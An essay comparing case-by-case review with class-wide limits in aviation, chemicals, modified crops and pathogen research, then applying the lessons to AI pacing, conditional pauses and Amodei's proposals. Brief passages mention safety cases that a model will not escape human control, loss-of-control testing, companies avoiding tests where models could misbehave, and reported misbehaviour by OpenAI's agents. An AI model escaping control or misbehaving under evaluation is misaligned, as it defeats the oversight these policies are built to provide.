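Regulators have judged new aircraft designs, chemicals, crops and laboratory experiments for decades, long enough for investigators to look back at what the regulators missed. Some regulators reviewed each change by itself, some made rules for a whole class of changes, and some switched from one method to the other.

### New software on an old aircraft

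The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX was the 12th model derived from it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. With some exceptions, the Changed Product Rule requires the manufacturer to show that the changed parts, and the parts those changes affect, meet current safety standards. The manufacturer doesn't have to reassess the rest of the aircraft.

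The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than the previous model's, and they tended to lift the nose in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on data from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 (both figures are from JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights MCAS received a false reading from the sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down. The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

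The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not work well for cumulative effects, how systems fit together, or how pilots would respond.

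The sensor shows why. Boeing had not changed it, and none of the changes affected it, so it fell outside the review. But the sensor affected MCAS, which was new, and connecting a new system to a safe old part can make that part unsafe. The team recommended that reviewers look at "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas a change affects.

MCAS also changed during the review. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it needed to move the tail further (up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 in the early design). Boeing didn't consistently update its safety documents to match. The FAA officials who assessed pilot training were comparing the new aircraft with the old one. After a decision to take MCAS out of the draft pilots' manual, they did not fully know about it, though it was one of the main differences between the two aircraft.

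Reviewing changes separately does not fully explain the crashes. A reviewer could have found the fault by examining MCAS alone, in its final form, and asking what would happen if its one sensor failed. The FAA was poorly placed to do this because it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not consider delegation unsafe in itself. The review also heard of undue pressure on the employees who did the checking. The majority staff of the House committee were harsher, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*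 (2020).

The technical team proposed reforming the review of changes rather than abandoning it. It wanted reviewers to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also wanted criteria for deciding when a design is too old to support modern safety features. The manufacturer would then have to alter such a design more deeply or apply for a new certificate, which would limit how many times it could amend the same design.

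The team had good reason to keep the basic method. Over the previous five years, airliners worldwide had only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and most of those aircraft were modified versions of earlier ones. In a 2020 study of aviation's lessons for AI safety, Will Hunt found that aviation companies were adopting AI slowly, partly because it was hard to show that it met the industry's strict standards. He saw little sign of companies competing to lower those standards, but AI laboratories, unlike aviation companies, have no comparable certificate that they could lose.

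Reforming the rule has taken much longer than grounding the aircraft. The FAA set up a committee on it in April 2024. Two years later, the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) still listed guidance on judging changes "from an integrated whole-aircraft system perspective" among the remaining tasks. The committee sent the FAA further recommendations in July 2026.

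### PFAS: one chemical after another

PFAS are a family of synthetic chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and many other products. People call them "forever chemicals" because many of them hardly break down in nature, as their bonds between carbon and fluorine are so strong.

Regulators have mostly dealt with chemicals individually. A 1976 US law requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, but it let tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stay on the market unless the agency acted against them. PFOS and PFOA, two of the most common PFAS chemicals, turned up in people's blood worldwide. In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and in 2006 eight companies agreed to eliminate PFOA by 2015.

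DuPont replaced PFOA with a close relative known as GenX. The EPA allowed this in 2009 on condition that the company capture or destroy 99% of what would otherwise escape. In 2017 people around Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in the river that supplied their drinking water. Much of it came from a different process at the same plant, which had been producing GenX as a by-product since about 1980. The EPA had reviewed GenX as a product for sale, and its condition did not cover that process.

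In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, stricter than the 20 nanograms it had set for PFOA in 2016. It later cut the PFOA figure to a small fraction of a nanogram, so replacing PFOA with GenX may still have been an improvement. But neither the company nor the regulator had good evidence of that when the switch began.

Regulators could never finish at this pace. The environmental group NRDC's *The Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* puts the number of related PFAS at nearly 8,000. An agency that fully assessed ten a year would need almost 800 years, and companies could invent more in the meantime.

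Sixteen scientists therefore argued for a class rule in *Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (Kwiatkowski, Andrews and colleagues, 2020). They reasoned that the PFAS studied so far are so persistent, so likely to accumulate or so hazardous that governments should treat the whole family as one class, starting by eliminating uses that people can do without. They also said, in the Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists Urge Business & Government to Treat PFAS Chemicals as a Class*, that this would avoid a cycle in which companies replace each restricted chemical with a similar one. By then, Maine and Washington had banned all PFAS in materials that touch food, and Denmark had banned them in paper food packaging. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS at once, with exceptions for certain uses.

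The replacement cycle is worse when the chemicals are persistent, because they accumulate. Suppose factories release one tonne of a chemical each year. If half of what is in the environment breaks down every year, the total never exceeds two tonnes. If none of it breaks down, there are 50 tonnes after 50 years. If regulators restrict that chemical after 25 years, the factories may switch to a related chemical that doesn't break down either. A reviewer who looked at the second chemical on the day of the switch would find none of it in the environment. After 50 years, there would be 25 tonnes of each chemical, the same total as without the restriction.

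Manufacturers usually object that the class includes solids, liquids and gases, and that knowing the toxicity of one is little help in predicting another's. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, called the scientists' paper misleading in a rebuttal published the same day (listed in Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists propose basis for managing PFAS as single class*). The industry's best example is the fluoropolymers, such as the coating on a nonstick pan, whose molecules are too large to pass easily into living cells. Kwiatkowski and colleagues would include these anyway, because making, using or discarding them can release smaller, toxic PFAS.

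Some scientists outside the industry share part of this objection. Anderson and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts in 2022 and found that most opposed assessing the health risks of all PFAS as one group, and did not think persistence alone justified doing so. The boundary of the class is also awkward, because a widely used definition from 2021 includes the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac).

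The two groups of scientists disagree less than it seems. The panel has a good point about measuring toxicity, because nobody can calculate a safe dose of GenX from studies of Teflon. But a government doesn't need to know exactly how toxic each chemical is to decide against adding more of any that will stay in the water for centuries. Medicines and heart implants would need exceptions to this class rule. Someone would have to judge those one at a time, but there would be fewer uses to judge than the thousands of chemicals the rule covers.

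The EPA tried a compromise for drinking water in 2024. It set a limit of 10 parts per trillion for each of three PFAS, including GenX, and added an index for mixtures. A water company divides the amount of each chemical by a reference level for that chemical and adds up the results. The total must not exceed 1. Water with 4 parts per trillion of each of the three would meet every separate limit but fail the index, because 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 1.2. In May 2025 the agency said it intended to withdraw the index and those three limits.

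### Genetically modified crops in America and Europe

The United States and the European Union disagreed about what to review in genetically modified crops. American policy since 1986 has been to review the product, on the reasoning that if a new maize plant is safe to eat and grow, it shouldn't matter how the breeder made it. European law since 1990 has based review on the process, so any crop made by certain techniques of genetic modification needs approval before anyone can grow or sell it.

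Neither side has kept strictly to its principle. For many years, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed a modified plant mainly if its developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, so review depended on how the plant was made. In Europe, breeders can expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the resulting crops are exempt from the rules because the methods have a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that newer, more precise gene editing is not exempt. Two plants that resist the same weedkiller can therefore face entirely different reviews. Canada follows the product principle more closely and reviews any plant with a new trait, even one produced by ordinary breeding.

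European rules required case-by-case evaluation and prior approval of genetically modified crops, but the EU approved no new ones for more than five years after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. No law imposed a moratorium, and officials continued to accept applications.

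The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been a general de facto moratorium that had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined. It also ruled against six European countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval before sale.

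The governments had taken a blanket position within a system that promised individual decisions. Because nobody had formally adopted a moratorium, they did not have to defend one, and companies had no refusals to appeal. Their demand had some merit, since people who wanted to avoid modified food had an interest in labels. If the governments had openly declared a moratorium with the same condition, everyone could at least have debated whether the condition was worth the delay.

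The moratorium ended in 2004, when the EU approved a modified sweetcorn, a year after passing its labelling and tracing rules. This is a small piece of evidence against the fear that a pause will last forever. But European farmers still grow almost no modified crops, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the growing of a crop even after the EU has approved it. Meanwhile, Europe imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed. In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace listed modified food among the technologies that people have held back, as evidence that societies can show such restraint. Europe is a good example, although it has limited the growing of modified crops much more than their import.

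Because North America and western Europe chose differently, researchers could compare them. For *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined about 900 publications. It found no sound evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions had followed similar patterns in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, and in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. This comparison would miss a small effect but should have revealed a large one. The committee also found that modified crops had not visibly sped up the growth of American yields, so Europe probably lost less food by refusing them than some of their supporters had claimed.

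The committee did find one serious problem that built up across farms. Some crops tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers could spray whole fields without harming the crop. Weeds evolved resistance because so many farmers relied on glyphosate year after year. Regulators could learn little about this from a safety review of one crop, because the result depends on how many farmers plant it and what else they spray. Regulators did better with crops that produce their own insecticide. They required farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby, where insects without resistance could survive and breed with the resistant ones. The committee found that this had delayed resistance where farmers followed the rule and the plants produced enough insecticide.

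On the main dispute, the committee favored reviewing the product, whatever method the breeder used. It wanted regulators to base the amount of testing on how novel a new variety's traits are, how harmful they might be and how many people or ecosystems they would reach. Some modified crops would need hardly any testing, and some conventional ones would need more than they get. This conflicts with the class-wide limits that Taleb and his colleagues want, though twenty years of good results cannot rule out the rare disasters they fear. The committee's evidence covers only crops that had reached the market, usually after some review, so we can infer little from it about what would have happened without any.

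### Experiments on dangerous viruses

Some biologists make viruses more dangerous to learn what to watch for in nature. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. In 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at one sent live anthrax to colleagues by mistake, and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room.

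That autumn the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The temporary pause covered the whole class of experiments and gave the government time to work out a policy. In 2016 an advisory board concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

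The Department of Health and Human Services ended its pause in December 2017 and began reviewing individual projects. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, other agencies remained under the pause unless they set up a similar review, and none did. In the department's system, the agency that wanted to fund a project first decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, the agency referred it to a committee of experts from across the department. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and gave advice that the agency could ignore.

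ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record, lists four projects that the committee reviewed over the life of the system. The committee accepted two in 2018, after changes to reduce the risks. The 2014 pause had applied to both. It decided that the risky parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, were not acceptable as proposed. GAO instead reports that the 2019 decision would have allowed the work with more precautions, but in both accounts the risky part did not go ahead.

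The committee rejected the risky parts of two of the four projects it reviewed, which suggests it was fairly strict, but other risky projects may never have reached it. All four came from one NIH institute, which was deciding whether its own proposals needed further review. GAO found that the department had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so the department could not be sure it was reviewing everything it should.

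It is hard to say how many projects the committee should have seen. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of that work would not create a virus capable of causing a pandemic, so these figures don't prove that hundreds of projects escaped review. But suppose 20 projects had deserved review and the institute referred four. Even a committee that made no mistakes would have missed the other 16.

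Nobody was adding up the risks either. GAO had recommended that one federal body assess the total risk from all laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including private ones, but by December 2025 the government had not acted. Each review could at best show that one experiment was reasonably safe, and nobody knew how many such experiments were going on.

Scientists objected when the advisory board proposed in 2023 to extend review to many more pathogens. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* called the proposal "a massive increase in the scope of federal oversight of microbiology" and warned that unclear rules would send many harmless experiments to review and slow work on infectious diseases.

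The government adopted a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a new policy and a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" research until that policy was ready. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait.) NIH (2025) announced that it would accept no requests for exceptions.

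The dispute over who chooses the cases then became public. NIH stated that staff at the same institute had identified projects that might fall under the order and then shortened the list using their own judgement. NIH's leaders ordered the full list paused, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The staff may have been protecting their institute's research or removing projects that plainly didn't belong. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards, and a further 172 awards were under consideration. Tuberculosis already kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it also does harm. Forty organisations protested in a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025).

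The new policy appeared in July 2026 and combines a ban on a class of research with individual review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment. Research that might fall into this class goes to a single independent body, which should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

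The policy also tries to fix the problem of referral. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might qualify, their institution must certify the answer, and a false answer can lose them federal funding for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If it audits the full quarter at random, a laboratory that gives one false answer a year has about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of having none of them audited in four years. This is a real deterrent if the auditors can recognise false answers.

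It is too early to know how well this works. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will administer the independent body and promises more details later. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to comply. It also leaves purely computational research legal in most cases, though it calls for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor what AI is making possible in biology.

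No one can tell from the results which of these systems was best. GAO interviewed eight experts, who split evenly on whether such research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Most knew of no outbreak that it had definitely caused, but one was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still disputed.

### Comparing the four

| Field | Do effects interact? | Can people reverse the harm? | Who chose what went to review? |
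|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes: new software, an old sensor and the crew | They can ground the aircraft, but not undo the deaths | The rule left out unchanged parts, and Boeing did much of the checking |
| PFAS | They add up, and companies swap one for another | Hardly, because many of the chemicals persist | Companies chose the replacements, and regulators chose which older chemicals to examine |
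| Modified crops | Mostly through widespread use, as with resistant weeds | They can stop selling seed, but resistant weeds remain | In Europe, the law, by technique; in America, partly the technique and partly the developer |
| Pathogen research | Risks add up across laboratories | They can stop a project, but perhaps not an outbreak | The funding agency until 2025; under the 2026 policy, researchers first, with audits |

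Interaction effects caused the most obvious failure, in the 737 MAX, but the table gives little support to the idea that they always make individual review fail. The aircraft experts wanted each review to cover more, and the requirement to plant ordinary crops beside insecticidal ones dealt with a shared problem without a ban. PFAS are the strongest case for regulating a whole class because the chemicals are numerous, persistent and easy to swap for one another. A class rule works less well when members of the class differ in the way that matters, as the National Academies committee thought modified crops did.

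The last column may matter as much as the other two. In the aircraft and pathogen cases, people with an interest in going ahead helped decide what an outsider would examine. A stricter reviewer would not have solved that problem, nor would a ban that relied on the same people to report what it covered. AI laboratories are in a similar position when they choose which internal models and experiments to show an evaluator. The shared service on which OpenAI's agents met in July 2026 resembles the MAX's sensor because someone reviewing only the new model would have had no reason to look at it.

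These histories can't show how often case-by-case evaluation succeeds, because investigators write long reports about aircraft that crash and chemicals that get into rivers, but seldom about the thousands of changes that caused no trouble. If reviewers approved 10,000 changes and four went badly wrong, the failure rate would be 0.04%, but a history of only those four would make the method look hopeless. A different selection of cases could make bans look just as bad. The four fields also have no shared definition of failure. For example, American exporters saw a delayed crop approval as a failure, while many European voters saw it as a success.

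AI also changes faster than any of these fields. Boeing applied for its amended certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double more than 15 times over a period that long. The FAA could ground one aircraft model for 20 months while engineers repaired it. If an AI accident took 20 months to investigate, developers might replace the AI model involved several times before the investigation ended.

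## Can case-by-case review be joined to limits on the whole?

The American policy of July 2026 on dangerous viruses already combines an overall limit with case-by-case review, because it bans funding for one class of research and sends doubtful projects to a reviewer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described a general method of this kind in "Mixed-Scanning" (1967). He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines anything odd the first picks up. A forecaster who photographed the whole sky in close-up would have too many pictures to study, but photographing only a familiar patch would mean missing storms elsewhere.

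Etzioni wrote partly in answer to Charles Lindblom's defence of small steps. He agreed that most decisions are small but thought a few large ones set their direction. Congress, for example, usually changed the defence budget only slightly from year to year. But between 1950 and 1951, as the United States went to war in Korea, the budget rose from about 5% of national output to about 10%, and stayed near the higher level after the war. Someone who studied only the small adjustments of the late 1950s would miss the earlier decision that explains most of the spending.

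For AI, a legislature would decide broadly how fast frontier models may improve and which uses to prohibit. Schools, hospitals and reviewers would then judge particular products within those limits, and the legislature would review the whole again every year or two, or after an accident. Etzioni never made very clear how to recognise a fundamental decision at the time. A laboratory that hands its model a little more of the research each month may never face one. So somebody has to review the whole on a schedule, even when no single proposal seems to call for it.

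### Promising in advance to stop

People can also agree now on what would make them stop later. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the usual form of such an agreement in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" (2024). If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until the model reliably refuses to do so. In the strictest version, a conditional pause, the developer stops building more capable models until the safeguards are ready.

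Even people who disagree about the future can make such a promise. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help with biological weapons gives up nothing by agreeing to stop if one does. Waiting until the condition is met also gives researchers more capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and compares aligning the models of that time to learning human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026 he thought spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

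But the developer has to keep the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. It also committed the company to pause if it could not meet those requirements, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026, after more than two years of learning, by its own account, about the framework's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic does itself, which is mainly to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Commitments that relate to competitors are in a separate appendix.

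So the company went from a promise about its own models to one that depends partly on what its rivals do. The change is defensible, because a laboratory that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, and a promise it would break under pressure wasn't worth much. But the new promise is harder for outsiders to check, because they need to know about several companies instead of one. Outside review has meanwhile become somewhat stronger. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes, a trust that helps govern the company can request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

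Geoffrey Irving doubts that conditional promises are easier to get. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he replies to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised the idea of one company pausing alone. If each company agrees to pause only when the others do, each has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have paused. Irving says companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. He would prefer one laboratory to stop its work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. A three-month trial with a one-in-five chance of bringing the others into a two-year pause would gain the world almost five months on average. In the four cases out of five where nobody followed, the laboratory would lose three months of its lead, which may be why none has tried it.

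### Braking before the cliff

A stricter kind of conditional pause relies on safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it addresses their concerns. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project argues against this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

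Companies could have to begin stopping long before their models test as dangerous. Let's say, as an invented threshold, that a model becomes dangerous once it can do 100-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis implies that a measured time horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, so companies would have to have stopped by the time their tests show about 43 hours. If stopping takes two months, horizons would grow by almost half in that time at METR's rate, so companies would have to begin at about 30 hours. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, so with margins this wide, a conditional pause is hardly different from an immediate one.

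Westover also objects that an auditor who examines only deployments would not count the risk of thieves stealing the methods for building a dangerous model from a company that never deploys one. A company that fears a bad verdict might also avoid testing its models on tasks where they could misbehave. Westover's more fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could go on much as before with the auditors' approval.

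Westover's preferred stopgap would limit the whole industry without requiring anyone to judge individual models. It would either bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research or cap their spending on computing for that research at a fraction of the current level. An inspector can check a date or a bill far more easily than a safety case. But these limits apply equally to careful and careless companies, so a company gains nothing from being careful. Westover still wants governments to use risk assessment when they choose the general pace, once the science behind it improves.

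### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's plan for legislation uses both kinds of limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed testing those above a threshold of computing power in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three). The government could block a model's deployment. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. The government could then also stop a model that a laboratory never means to sell, which a review of public releases would miss.

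The first three principles deal with one model or one company at a time. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. A government agency or a licensed tester would examine the model, and embedded evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. The other two principles would limit AI development as a whole, one by setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the other by moderating how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

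For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, uses a model to estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

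A 90-day wait can delay progress by less than 90 days because the laboratory keeps working with its older model. If the old model lets researchers do two days' work in a day and the new one lets them do two and a half, they do 180 days' work during the wait instead of 225. They can then make up the missing 45 days' work in 18 days with the new model. A wait lengthens each generation by the full 90 days only if nobody works on the next model in the meantime.

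Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He thinks the 14-day wait would do more, delaying the automation of research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Both men may be right, since a delay can set a company back a lot against its competitors and still do very little to slow the technology.

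The words "significantly greater" could also weaken the rule. A company that built six models, each 15% more capable than the last by some measure, would more than double capability without any single step looking significant.

The fifth principle is the vaguest. Two weeks before Amodei published it, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that everyone was discussing "pacing" but nobody knew what it meant in practice. He prefers pacing to a pause because a government could let development speed up when the government felt secure and slow it when institutions were struggling. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating how soon systems above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. This definition is clear enough, but applying it requires measuring capability, and the tests for that are poor.

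### The plan's critics

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs. If these came to $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of a laboratory's $10 billion budget but 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget. The computing-power threshold in Amodei's June proposal answers much of this objection, because it would exempt most start-ups. But it would also exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates also worry about.

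*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks thought product liability should discipline AI companies, without an approval regime. Amodei wants both liability and an approval regime. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Liability can handle an AI essay marker that leaks pupils' data, but it works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and some disasters would leave nobody alive to sue.

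The political communication scholar Dave Karpf distrusts the embedded evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing seem to him more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they would soon apply for the engineers' jobs or be "glorified apprentices". If the companies or their investors paid them properly, they would not be independent.

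METR's work partly supports both sides. It published embarrassing details about OpenAI's agents, but it relies on companies to invite it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic could redact what it published. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators, which answers Karpf's point about government force. A levy on the companies could fund evaluators without making them depend on any one company's goodwill, though they would still have much better-paid jobs within easy reach.

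Some critics distrust the motive behind the plan. Scientific American reported that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. If the sceptics are right, that is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the law, but it doesn't show whether a waiting period would work.

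People who want a pause mostly support the first three principles but think the plan is far too weak. Lifland expects that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed, as slowly as the competition allowed. Mowshowitz says Amodei has an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution make the risk small. Mowshowitz accepts that this is roughly true of today's systems but not of superintelligence. So they disagree with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. A few months' delay would help if it takes a year or two, but would make little difference if it takes twenty.

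OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar to a series of conditional pauses. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Westover's objection also applies here, because somebody has to decide what counts as proof. None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one expert told Stanton that the White House would veto whatever they passed.

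### Building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes being able to stop from deciding to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says safe development depends on progress on safety, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Better reviews help people judge the risk, but correctly finding that the next model is too dangerous won't prevent its development unless someone can stop it.

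Carlsmith therefore argues for "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. He complains that opponents of restraint often ignore the basic logic that if they admit humanity might survive only by slowing down, and refuse to prepare for that, "then our plan is to die" in the cases where slowing down is necessary. Someone who thinks a halt will probably never be needed can still accept this argument, just as someone who expects no fire can pay for a fire station. But governments that have brakes may use them, so anyone who thinks they would use them badly has a reason to oppose building them.

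Carlsmith distinguishes between red-lighting, which halts progress, and green-lighting, in which some institution approves further steps when they are safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to design. An international body that green-lights models would have to examine them closely, and countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets with their rivals. One could halt first and work out the approvals later, but Carlsmith warns that if the halt can't last long, the question of approvals will soon become urgent.

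Research on algorithms is the main way AI progress could continue during a halt, and it is also the weak point of MIRI's draft treaty. If inspectors control 99% of the world's AI computing power, and secret research makes methods three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years the remaining 1% can do as much as the whole supply could at the start. This assumes that people outside the halt obtain the best methods, but it explains why Carlsmith thinks even a determined effort might not last.

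Restraint can also do harm. Carlsmith is most worried that international schemes would concentrate power and put AI development in fewer hands, and that a clumsy scheme would give authoritarian governments an advantage. Schemes that include green-lighting carry a greater risk of concentrating power, since the institution that approves every step would itself be very powerful. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine case-by-case review with limits on the whole. A plain halt would leave officials less to decide, but it couldn't let a good system through.

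### A flat ban among the reviews

A legislature can regulate some things as a class and review others individually. The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices outright, requires checks on each system in areas it calls high-risk, such as hiring, and leaves most other software alone. A new ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

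The ban can cover a whole class of apps because the class is defined by its use. Nobody needs to test whether one app that undresses people is safer than another, and banning them all loses almost nothing of value. Such a ban can also take effect sooner than individual review. The amendment that added the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards for checking them weren't ready.

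The boundary is harder to draw when a general program can do the same thing. In January 2026 regulators in several countries were investigating Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, because people had used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs. Because Grok also answers questions and writes code, an official has to review it individually, checking what it does in practice and how good its safeguards are. With the class rule in place, the official doesn't have to argue about whether undressing people might ever be worth the harm.

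### When does a changed model need a new review?

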